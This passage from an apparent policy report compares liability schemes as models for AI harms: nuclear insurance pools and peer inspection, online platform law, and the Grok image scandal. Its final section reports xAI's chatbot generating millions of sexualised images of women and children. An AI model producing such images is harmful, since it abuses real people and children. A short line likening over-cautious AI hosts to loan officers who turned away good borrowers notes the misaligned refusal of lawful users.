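The stakes also differed from those in a riot. Chapkovski's largest fine was worth 35 cents, and the students did not know one another's identities, so nobody had to fear revenge. A resident who confronted a crowd to save a few shillings could lose his house. The Philippine loans were worth more to their borrowers, starting at roughly $18 to $90, but a woman who pressed a neighbour for a late payment was not risking her life.

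In the laboratory, each group faced a possible fine fifteen times in one session, and the borrowers had a payment due every week. Both could learn quickly what happened if they let someone off. A hundred might go decades without a serious riot, so few residents would have paid for one. An AI operator that handles misuse every day is more like the borrowers in this respect.

### Payers who can block the harm

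A firm that can refuse a request has a power the students lacked. Attanasio and colleagues describe a game by Fischer that included a similar power. Players with limited information about each other took more risks under joint liability because they expected their partners to cover the losses. This increase was smaller when partners had to approve each other's projects in advance. In other games, played in a Peruvian market, joint liability greatly reduced risk-taking if players could choose their partners.

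When borrowers did not guarantee each other's loans, the Green Bank was itself a single payer with this kind of power. In a second trial, Giné and Karlan randomly assigned 124 new villages to joint liability, individual liability, or joint liability for the first loan only. The bank's officers spent about 90 minutes more a week on repayment work at each individual-liability centre than at each joint-liability one. This difference is large compared with the average of 108 minutes for all centres, but the comparison covers only 44 centres. In Leyte, ending joint liability brought no such increase.

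The officers could also decide not to lend. They opened centres in 27 of the 43 joint-liability villages, 23 of the 41 individual-liability villages, and 18 of the 40 villages where joint liability covered only the first loan. Officers told the researchers that they were unwilling to lend in some areas without guarantors. If so, some women who would have repaid never got the chance to borrow, much as an over-cautious AI host turns away lawful users. But the gap between 27 and 23 could easily be due to chance. The officers' explanation also does not explain the lowest figure, 18, very well, because those villages had guarantors at first.

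This selection also weakens the trial's finding that default was no higher under individual liability. If officers avoided the riskiest villages when the bank bore the loss, the remaining borrowers would have been safer than average.

The experiment closest to an AI host's position concerns online platforms. In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) had participants play providers under a notice rule, which gives providers a reason to remove too much content.

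Fiala and Husovec tested whether an outside body that settles disputes could correct this. With a suitable fee structure, it significantly reduced unnecessary removals and made providers' decisions more accurate. Most of the improvement came from the people who had posted content, who now had a reason to challenge its removal. A right to appeal could therefore reduce over-blocking by AI hosts too, if users used it, but someone whose photo edit an app refuses may try another app instead of appealing.

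The experiment compared providers with and without the dispute body, and all of them faced liability. It therefore tested a remedy for over-blocking and did not measure how much harm liability leads providers to prevent. The providers also responded to complaints, whereas an AI operator would often have to detect misuse before anyone complained.

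## Nuclear operators who must pay for each other's accidents

American nuclear operators have far more at stake than the students and borrowers in the experiments. After a serious accident at one plant, the law can require every reactor owner in the country to pay up to about $158 million per reactor, however well it ran its own plants. Operators also inspect each other's plants, much like the residents of a hundred who did keep watch, but it is less clear that they do so because of the charge.

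### Who pays, and in what order

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when many people thought private companies would not build reactors unless the law limited what they could owe. Under the Act, a reactor's owner takes on all liability for nuclear harm to the public, and gives up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, gives the current amounts.

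| Order | Who pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | The private insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
| Third | The same owners, if a court finds that the money may run out | A further 5 per cent, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Last | Congress decides whether to provide more | None set |

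Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. The site's insurer pays $500 million, and the owners split the other $9.5 billion at $100 million per reactor. Lawyers call the owners' payment a retrospective premium because it is due only after an accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the $9.5 billion would take over four years. Together, the insurer and the owners can owe at most about $16.3 billion for one accident.

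The owner of the reactor that failed pays $100 million in this example, the same as owners who did nothing wrong. It may also lose its plant, which is a strong reason to be careful. But once its insurance runs out, it bears only about 1 per cent of the harm that its reactor does to the public. The shared charge therefore does much more to make owners worry about accidents at each other's reactors than about accidents at their own.

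No American accident has yet triggered the shared charge. The most expensive was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That was roughly half of the $140 million then available from the first layer.

### How operators inspect each other

A presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that the operators fund. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described how it worked in about 2010.

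INPO inspected every site every two years, with a team of about twenty people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other operators for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two.

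Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president revealed every grade at a private meeting of the chief executives of all 26 operating companies. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The others might lend staff to help.

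The grades also affected insurance. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require owners to insure their sites against cleanup costs, and the minimum cover is now $1.06 billion. The only seller is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, which means its customers own it, so the operators share these losses too. NEIL staff could look at INPO's grades, and sites with good grades paid lower premiums. An operator that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had arranged equally strict oversight, and none had ever tried.

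INPO's best-known success was at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant where its inspectors had reported serious problems since December 1984, including staff asleep at work. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to close. When the company proposed a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Despite years of complaints, INPO got its way only after the government had shut the plant.

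INPO now has about 300 staff and 60 people on loan, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with one of its executives. It has also started to monitor stations continuously, with every station reporting the same data. Just under 70 per cent of stations are in the category that needs the least attention, and INPO wants 90 per cent in that category by 2030.

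Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the 95 operating reactors earned the highest marks in the NRC's yearly assessments. If INPO still grades as it did in 2010, its grades separate good plants from excellent ones far better than the NRC's do, and so give executives something to compete over.

The National Commission credits INPO with part of the industry's improvement since the 1980s, including fewer emergency shutdowns. But federal regulators were also inspecting plants throughout this period, and there is no group of American reactors outside INPO for comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO's board as 12 chief executives and 2 presidents, all from member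 companies.

INPO also keeps its reports secret. The campaign group Public Citizen obtained 56 of them and compared them with the NRC's reports on the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO had raised in all eight areas it evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Secrecy may make operators franker with their inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone acted on the findings.

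### Was it the charge or the fear of closure?

Joseph Rees gives the standard account of this change in *Hostages of Each Other*, and calls the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. Officials told him that before 1979 each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". The companies learned from the accident at Three Mile Island that one careless operator could turn the public and the government against all of them. This threat to the industry's future, more than any insurance payment, made them hostages of each other.

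The timing supports Rees. Congress added the shared charge in 1975, but Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the operators set up no effective system of mutual policing until after the accident. Four years is a short trial, and the operators may have thought a serious accident too unlikely to plan for. Still, the shared charge had not led them to create INPO before the accident, and the accident that prompted them to do so cost the other owners nothing under the scheme.

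INPO's budget also suggests that the shared charge was not operators' main reason for funding it. The 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors then running. For the shared charge alone to justify that fee, at today's maximum of $158 million per reactor, INPO would have to cut the annual chance of an accident that used up the whole second layer by about 0.6 percentage points. The worst American accident did not use up the first layer. Operators had better reasons to pay, since a safer plant also breaks down less often and a discredited industry might not be allowed to run plants.

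INPO also works with plants in Canada, Mexico, Romania and South Africa, whose owners do not pay into the American pool. Its executive told Gallier that it does exactly the same work at Koeberg in South Africa as at Byron in Illinois, so peer inspection evidently does not depend on the shared charge. The executive said the plants have a common interest because a significant event at any of them makes trouble for the whole industry.

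Government power seems to matter more. The National Commission thought the main motive for safety was that neither voters nor the government would tolerate many accidents. It contrasted INPO with a voluntary scheme under which American investment banks assessed their own risks from 2004. The regulator ended that scheme as a failure four years later. Trout reports an argument that self-regulation in the nuclear industry lasts only while the government threatens to regulate more.

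Shared money probably does help to sustain the system. An operator that ignored INPO would pay more to NEIL and might lose its cover, which it needs to keep its licence. But owners pay these premiums every year, whereas residents of a hundred faced only a charge that might never come.

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide mistakes. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that they settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners. If AI firms shared a reputation and one of them made a dangerous mistake, they too could either fix it or keep it quiet, and keeping it quiet would often be cheaper.

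### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy, because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did over $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because the shared layer would apply once for each reactor. Victims and taxpayers would bear the remaining $42 billion or more.

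Supporters reply that the scheme guarantees victims a source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might provide more slowly or not at all, and that it has cost taxpayers little. Their reply answers a complaint about compensation better than one about incentives, and the cost has been low partly because no very large accident has happened.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), an earlier paper on AI, gives a better reply to the second complaint. Bankruptcy already caps what a company pays. If the law sets a cap above that level and makes the company insure up to it, victims get more than they would under unlimited liability. This argument seems right for a small utility. It is weaker for a very rich company, which could pay more than the cap and has less reason to prevent the largest disasters if it doesn't have to.

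### Proposals for AI developers

Several writers want to apply this model to the few companies that train the most capable AI models. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes the scheme closest to the hundred's liability. If one firm caused a catastrophe and could not pay for it all, the others would have to cover the rest. Suppose one of five firms does $50 billion of damage but has only $20 billion. If the other four were equally risky, each would owe $7.5 billion. Friedman expects this threat to make firms watch each other, share safety tools and agree on outside audits.

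In the simplest version Friedman considers, the firm at fault pays until it has nothing left. That avoids the weakness in Price-Anderson, where the careless owner and the careful ones owe the same. But he thinks it might be better to keep some firms afloat, such as one close to a safety breakthrough, so he also considers making the others pay sooner. His formula for dividing the cost among them is unconvincing. It would estimate each firm's riskiness from figures such as computing power, model size and revenue, but these mostly measure a firm's size, so a firm that doubled its spending on safety would owe just as much as before.

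In a 2025 article, Trout doubts that a charge after the event would be enough, given how nuclear operators behaved between 1975 and 1979. He proposes requiring a few leading developers each to buy at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, and barring them from using insurers they own individually. They could form a mutual like NEIL. If they failed to, the government would force the insurance industry to cover them jointly at a higher price. Insurers told him they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for smaller policies of this kind. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, so a firm would notice the expense long before any disaster. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research.

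*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a dedicated mutual insurer for AI developers, alongside government support for the very largest losses. Its contributors include people from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, not all of whom endorse every claim. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) is more cautious about copying the nuclear scheme, predicting disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover to require for incidents of different severity. A radiation leak is usually easier to recognise than a power cut that an AI system may have contributed to.

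All these proposals mainly concern catastrophes. A fake nude that does £5,000 of harm would never trigger them, and even a million such pictures might not count as a single event. Trout also warns that insurers find it harder to reduce losses when somebody causes the harm on purpose. Such a pool might therefore make developers guard against someone using a model to attack a power grid, while leaving everyday misuse to other laws.

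### What a pool would need

A pool works best with few members, because each then bears a large enough share of the losses to make watching the others worthwhile. AI meets this condition, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind over 80 per cent of deployments. But the same concentration makes the risk harder to share. If all three models had the same flaw, no unharmed members would be left to pay, whereas a pump failure at one nuclear plant does not usually spread to another.

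Membership would also have to be compulsory. Anyone who runs a reactor in the United States needs a licence, which comes with the insurance duties. Reactors below 100 megawatts are exempt from the shared charge, and the government covers part of their liability instead. A similar exemption for small AI developers would spare them a ruinous bill, but one of them could cause an accident that damaged the whole industry.

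Members of an AI pool would need to inspect each other's firms. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims. INPO's inspectors can borrow an engineer from another utility because most American plants use similar, well-known designs. An engineer on loan from a rival AI firm might learn how to build a better model. Officials raised the same objection to creating a body like INPO for oil companies, and INPO is now drafting confidentiality agreements with developers of new reactors who want to protect their designs. An AI pool could avoid this problem by using only permanent inspectors, but it would then lose many of the people who understand the systems best.

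Finally, competitors who agree on how carefully to release their products may break competition law. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal, but would add an explicit exemption to the statute to remove doubt. The exemption would need limits, because firms could use the same meetings to keep out new competitors or to agree to take less care. Trout sees a version of this danger in fault-based liability, where courts tend to judge a firm by its industry's usual practice. A single insurer covering every developer could save money by keeping that practice lax, so he prefers to combine the pool with strict liability.

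## How online platforms responded to liability for what users did

Some users of online platforms break the law every day, whereas a nuclear operator may never have an accident. Since 1996, legislators and judges in the United States and Europe have repeatedly changed platforms' liability for what users do. Researchers can treat each change as a rough natural experiment by comparing what platforms did before and after it. These comparisons are rarely clean, because most of the laws applied to every large platform in a country at once.

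| Law | When a platform is liable | The most it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US, 1996) | Almost never for what users post, apart from exceptions such as copyright and federal crimes | Usually nothing |
| Copyright safe harbours (US, 1998) | If it loses the safe harbour, for example by ignoring a valid notice, and a court then holds it responsible for the infringement | $150,000 for each work |
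| NetzDG (Germany, 2017) | If it systematically mishandles complaints about illegal posts | €50 million |
| FOSTA (US, 2018) | If it intends to promote prostitution or knowingly supports sex trafficking | 25 years in prison for the people who run it, plus damages |
| Digital Services Act (EU, fully in force 2024) | If it ignores notices of illegal content or neglects the required procedures | 6 per cent of worldwide revenue |

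### Platforms that owed nothing

In 1991 an American federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because CompuServe had no chance to review the text first. In 1995 a New York court reached the opposite result for Prodigy, largely because Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive language.

In Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, Congress removed the added legal risk that platforms faced if they checked users' posts. One part of the section bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. Another protects a platform that removes objectionable material in good faith, even if the material is lawful. A platform is therefore protected from liability for users' posts whether or not it checks them. In *Zeran v America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection continues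 even after a victim complains. The judges feared that making services liable once they were notified would lead them to remove whatever anyone objected to.

Congress said it wanted to preserve a competitive free market on the internet. Spier and Van Loo point out that Congress had almost no economic research on platforms to guide it, whereas American courts imposed strict liability on manufacturers in the 1960s after decades of scholarship.

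Platforms used this freedom in very different ways. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes how Craigslist, a classified advertising site, removed its "adult" section in 2010 after 17 state attorneys general pressed it over prostitution and trafficking. It did so even though Section 230 protected it from most lawsuits. Buyers and sellers then moved to a rival, Backpage, which was earning $135 million a year by 2015, according to *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022).

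Backpage monitored its advertisements. *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a draft paper by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, cites a Senate investigation which found that the site deleted words that hinted the person for sale was a child, such as "lolita" and "amber alert", and then published the rest of the advertisement. The company could evidently find the worst material, but it hid the evidence because the advertisers were its customers.

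Section 230 therefore made it legally safe for platforms to monitor users but gave them no reason to do it. Many did it anyway to please advertisers and users. Nobody can say how much more they would have done if they had been liable, because the immunity covered all American platforms from the web's early years. The immunity applies only to what other people post, so it is much less clear that it covers a picture made by the platform's own AI system.

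### Copyright and removal on request

Section 230 does not cover copyright, which Congress dealt with in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) sets out the Act's conditions in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. A host that stores users' files is protected from liability if it promptly removes a file after a notice from the copyright owner and closes the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. It must also act on any infringement it knows about. But the Act does not require a host to monitor its service, and courts have held that only knowledge of specific infringing files counts. The managers of a video site who know only in general that users upload pirated films can therefore wait for notices before acting.

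As under other notice rules, the host has little reason to check whether a request is correct. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield took a sample from more than 108 million requests, nearly all of which asked Google to remove links from its web search in 2013. In about 4 per cent, the material plainly did not match the copyrighted work, which would mean about 4.5 million mistaken requests in six months. About 28 per cent had features that raised clear questions about their validity. The figures are old, and they count doubtful requests rather than wrongful removals, since Google refused some of them, but they show how many mistakes a host will pass on if it never checks.

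If a host removes a user's file, the user can send a counter-notice, and the host can restore the file after about two weeks unless the copyright owner sues. This protects users who are sure of their rights and willing to face a lawsuit, but someone who only wanted to share a clip will probably give up.

Some platforms went further than the Act required. YouTube, which the media company Viacom sued in 2007, built a system called Content ID that compares each upload with files supplied by copyright owners. The owner can block a match or collect the advertising money from it. The lawsuit may have encouraged YouTube to monitor uploads, but so did the prospect of sharing revenue with film studios and record companies, an incentive that victims of fake nudes cannot offer.

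The file-sharing service Napster kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers, and in 2001 an appeals court said it could be liable for failing to use that index to block infringement. Napster could not comply with the court's order and shut down. Grokster and StreamCast designed their software without a central index, so they had no control over it after release. The Supreme Court ruled against them anyway in 2005, because they had courted Napster's former users and promoted infringement. Even so, basing liability on control had given them a reason to give up control, and an AI developer could do so by publishing its model's weights.

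### Standing by and taking part

The residents of a hundred had to pay for riot damage even if they had only stood by. American courts usually require more than standing by before they make a company pay for a customer's wrongdoing, as the Supreme Court explained in *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023).

In January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS. One victim's family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a law that makes a person liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. The family said the companies had known for years that ISIS used their services to recruit and raise money, but had done too little to stop it. The companies' recommendation software had also shown ISIS material to people likely to be interested.

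The justices unanimously ruled for the companies. To be liable, a company must consciously take part in the wrong and help it succeed. These companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and their software matched all kinds of content to viewers in the same way. The family had alleged no other link between the companies and the nightclub attack. The Court also found no general duty to cut off customers who use a service for crime. It allowed that the result might differ if a platform deliberately chose to promote a terrorist group's posts.

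The Court took a similar approach to copyright on 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications v Sony Music Entertainment*. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices identifying accounts whose users were sharing music illegally. Cox's thirteen-strike policy started with polite requests and could end with closing the account. Ochoa reports that over the two years Cox closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

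An appeals court held in 2018 that this policy was too weak to qualify for the safe harbour. A jury later awarded the record companies $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to the infringement. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable on this ground only if it intends people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve customers known to be infringing is not enough. The record companies' safe-harbour argument also failed, because failing to meet the safe harbour's conditions does not by itself make a provider liable.

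Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, but thought Cox did not know enough to have intended to help users infringe copyright. A notice identified an internet connection, which might serve a whole family or a hospital, but not the person who had shared the song. This reasoning would give less protection to an AI operator that can see which account sent each request.

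Sotomayor also warned that internet providers now face no realistic risk of liability, whatever they know about their users. Ochoa expects firms that store files to keep removing them after a notice, because the firms can still face other kinds of copyright liability that do not depend on intent, and the safe harbour protects them from those too. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says that the ruling will make it harder to hold AI companies liable when their users infringe copyright. Congress could change this by amending the Copyright Act.

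The two rulings make it safer for a firm to look for misuse, since knowledge alone does not create liability, but they also give it less reason to act on what it finds. Cox closed only 32 accounts, which suggests that a provider may do little when it loses a paying customer with each closure and the legal threat seems remote.

### FOSTA and the sites that closed or moved

In 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230 through the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which removed immunity from sites that knowingly assist, facilitate or support sex trafficking. Trafficking here means commercial sex that involves force, fraud, coercion or anyone under 18. The Act also made it a crime to run a platform with the intent to promote prostitution.

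Craigslist closed its American personals section two days after the Senate passed the bill on 21 March, before it became law. Advertisements for commercial sex dominated the section, but the closure also shut out people looking for ordinary dates. The Erotic Review, where customers rated sex workers, blocked American visitors until December 2019.

Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April, five days before FOSTA became law, and relied on older statutes. *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (Shah, 2026), a review of economic research, nevertheless credits FOSTA with closing the site. GAO concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the seizure and the law on the market.

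Much of the business soon moved to other sites. Zeng and colleagues tracked advertisements on 14 sites and found that the total fell sharply after the closures, then recovered to near its old level within six months. Sites outside American jurisdiction accounted for about three-quarters of the growth at the remaining sites. GAO reports that many owners moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, which made it harder for the police to collect evidence.

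Zeng and colleagues compared 153 American cities to measure how closing Backpage and Craigslist's personals section affected crime. Any effect should have been largest where people had used those sites most. They found no effect on prostitution arrests, reported trafficking cases, rapes or killings of women. Advertisers quickly moved to other sites, which would explain this. But the figures for rape and homicide include all victims, so a rise that affected only sex workers could be too small to see. The trafficking count also misses cases that nobody reported.

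The later draft paper by Zeng, Chen and colleagues uses prices to give a more favourable account. If fewer children were for sale, the price for the youngest people should have risen. On a review site that stayed open, prices for the youngest group rose by 7 to 17 per cent relative to those for older people. Some of the remaining advertising sites had also tightened their rules about minors. However, the review site did not let anyone record an age below 18, so the researchers had to infer who might be a minor. Prices for young adults could also have risen because sites became wary of anyone who looked young. The price rise is therefore some evidence that platforms became more careful, but it does not show how many children escaped trafficking.

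Shah cites a survey of 98 sex workers in which 73 per cent said they felt less economically stable after Backpage closed and 33.8 per cent reported more violence from clients. This appears to be the survey in Hacking//Hustling's *Erased*, a study by sex workers. It recruited people through social media and activist networks, and these people were probably more likely than most sex workers to have been harmed by the closure. The project also questioned people who worked mainly on the street, and the Daily Dot reports that most of them described no direct effect. That difference makes it more plausible that losing the websites caused the online workers' difficulties.

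These findings may not conflict with the crime figures. A woman who loses her usual site may lose income for months and take clients she would once have refused, even if her city's homicide rate stays the same. In December 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) and others were still asking the government to study the law's effects on health and safety, and called the existing research limited.

Prosecutors rarely used the new crime FOSTA created. GAO found one criminal case under it by March 2021, and one civil claim, which a court had dismissed. Officials explained that the law was new and older statutes worked well. These counts leave out lawsuits under a separate trafficking statute, which FOSTA also made easier to bring against platforms. Craigslist had closed its personals section without waiting to see how often the law would be enforced. The section was a small part of its business,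 so Craigslist gave up little to avoid a risk that could have threatened the whole company.

FOSTA mainly led to withdrawal and relocation, with weaker signs that monitoring improved. An AI law that relied on a similar threat of liability might quickly drive cautious firms out of image editing and leave more of the market to operators abroad.

### Germany's deadline for removing posts

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, took effect in October 2017. It required large social networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and usually gave them a week for less obvious cases. Networks could be fined for systematic failures, but not for a single wrong decision. Because the fines applied to leaving illegal posts up but not to removing lawful ones, critics expected platforms to delete almost anything users reported.

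The first official reports, which covered January to June 2018, did not support this. Facebook and YouTube both left most of the reported material up. According to figures from the Berlin research institute HIIG (2018), Facebook acted on 362 of the 1,704 items that users reported under the law, and YouTube acted on 58,297, roughly a quarter of the items reported to it. YouTube made 93 per cent of its removals within 24 hours.

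Facebook's total was suspiciously small, and Germany fined the company in 2019 for under-reporting complaints. Platforms also removed many posts under their own rules and did not have to include those removals in the figures. The reports therefore cannot show whether the law made Facebook delete more in total.

In a more recent study, The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), legal experts examined comments that had disappeared from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Between 87.5 and 99.7 per cent of the deleted comments were legal, depending on the sample. Germany had the highest figures, with 99.7 per cent on Facebook and 98.9 per cent on YouTube. These results seem at first to show massive over-blocking.

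Tech Policy Press' *Most comments deleted from social media platforms in Germany, France and Sweden* suggests that fear of fines made platforms too cautious in Germany. But it says the study could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. Even in France and Sweden, at least 87.5 per cent of deleted comments were legal, so Germany's NetzDG law can explain only a small part of the German share. The figure also doesn't show how much lawful speech was lost. If users post 10,000 comments and 300 are deleted, 299 of them legal, then 99.7 per cent of the deleted comments were legal, but only about 3 per cent of all comments were lost.

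In *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany* (2024), Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues examined individual moderation decisions, and the reasons for them, at a medium-sized German platform with about 720,000 posts a month. Their view of the law often differed from the moderators'. The platform removed legal posts that its moderators wrongly thought illegal, and also left illegal posts up. Excessive caution would explain only the wrongful removals, so confusion about the law was probably important too. Wagner and colleagues recommend legal training for moderators and more time for each decision, though short deadlines make it harder to give them that time.

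NetzDG seems to have reduced some of the harm. An early draft of a study by Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023) found that refugee-related tweets by far-right users became 4 per cent less toxic. The later version, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2024), also found that hate crimes against refugees fell by 1 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media use, roughly the difference between an average place and one with clearly more such use. People also used the moderated platforms more, so stricter moderation did not drive them away overall.

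The estimated effect on crime is small, and it relies on the assumption that places with a lot of far-right activity online would otherwise have followed similar trends to places with little. That is uncertain, because tension over refugees was already changing after the large arrivals of 2015 and 2016. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that making a host pay can reduce harm by its users, because it measures the harm itself and not only the number of deletions.

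People still disagree about whether the benefit justifies the lost speech. In *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, Alkiviadou (2025) argues that tight deadlines, vague law and automated tools lead platforms to remove lawful posts. Alkiviadou works for The Future of Free Speech, which produced the study of deleted comments. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) defend moderation but want clear, narrow rules based on existing law. They also suggest that a language model could soften the wording of a hateful post, which would distort debate less than deleting it.

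### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act largely replaced NetzDG in 2024. It keeps a notice rule for hosts and bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. A host does not lose its protection by voluntarily searching for illegal content. This provision addresses the problem raised by the Prodigy case.

The Act also includes rules to limit careless removal. Platforms must give a user reasons for removing a post, and the user can appeal to the platform and then to an outside dispute body, much like the one in Fiala and Husovec's experiment. Platforms must suspend people who often send baseless complaints. Services with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and take steps to reduce the risks their systems create, so they cannot rely entirely on complaints.

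European regulators have often punished platforms for failures of procedure. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) includes two examples. Germany fined the messaging service Telegram €5.125 million in 2022, under NetzDG, because it had no proper channel for complaints and no legal agent in the country. The European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in December 2025, under the Digital Services Act, over misleading "verified" badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. Neither fine was for leaving a particular illegal post online.

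A regulator can check whether a platform has a complaints channel much more easily than it can judge millions of posts, and fines for lacking required procedures give platforms no direct reason to delete lawful speech. But a platform can have every required procedure and still act too late. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) reports that removal did not reduce how much illegal content people saw.

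## AI tools that were misused while a host or operator could have stopped it

Within weeks of the European Commission fining X in December 2025, people were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures. A social network normally has to find and remove such pictures after users post them, but here the firm's own software made and posted them.

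Other firms in recent AI cases had less control. They hosted a model, listed an app, or sold computing power to a customer they knew little about. Some responded within days, while others took years. Fines and court orders rarely prompted them to act.

### Grok's sexualised images

Elon Musk's company xAI developed and operated Grok and, as the owner of X, was also the host, so it could stop the misuse without anyone else's help. SpaceX, another Musk company, has since bought xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.

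Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, according to heise online's *Media report*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while competitors had several dozen. The original article, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, reports that xAI embraced sexual material as part of a push to become more popular. These accounts rely partly on unnamed insiders. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, compares the size of xAI's safety team with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, or at least about 28 million users per team member.

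Interest in the image tool rose sharply on 31 December 2025, after Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaigning group, put the number of sexualised images at just over three million, including images of men and children.

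The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The Center also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, so some of these images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, although Vergnolle describes them all that way.

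xAI had clear notice within days. By 3 January, as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported, Grok's account had posted that "lapses in safeguards" had come to light. A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its managers knew, but better evidence soon followed. On 5 January the research group AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), based on more than 20,000 of the images. xAI could have done the same count sooner, since it had all of them.

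Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on the same day and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. On 6 January X's head of product wrote, without mentioning the images, that four days that month had brought the highest engagement in the company's history.

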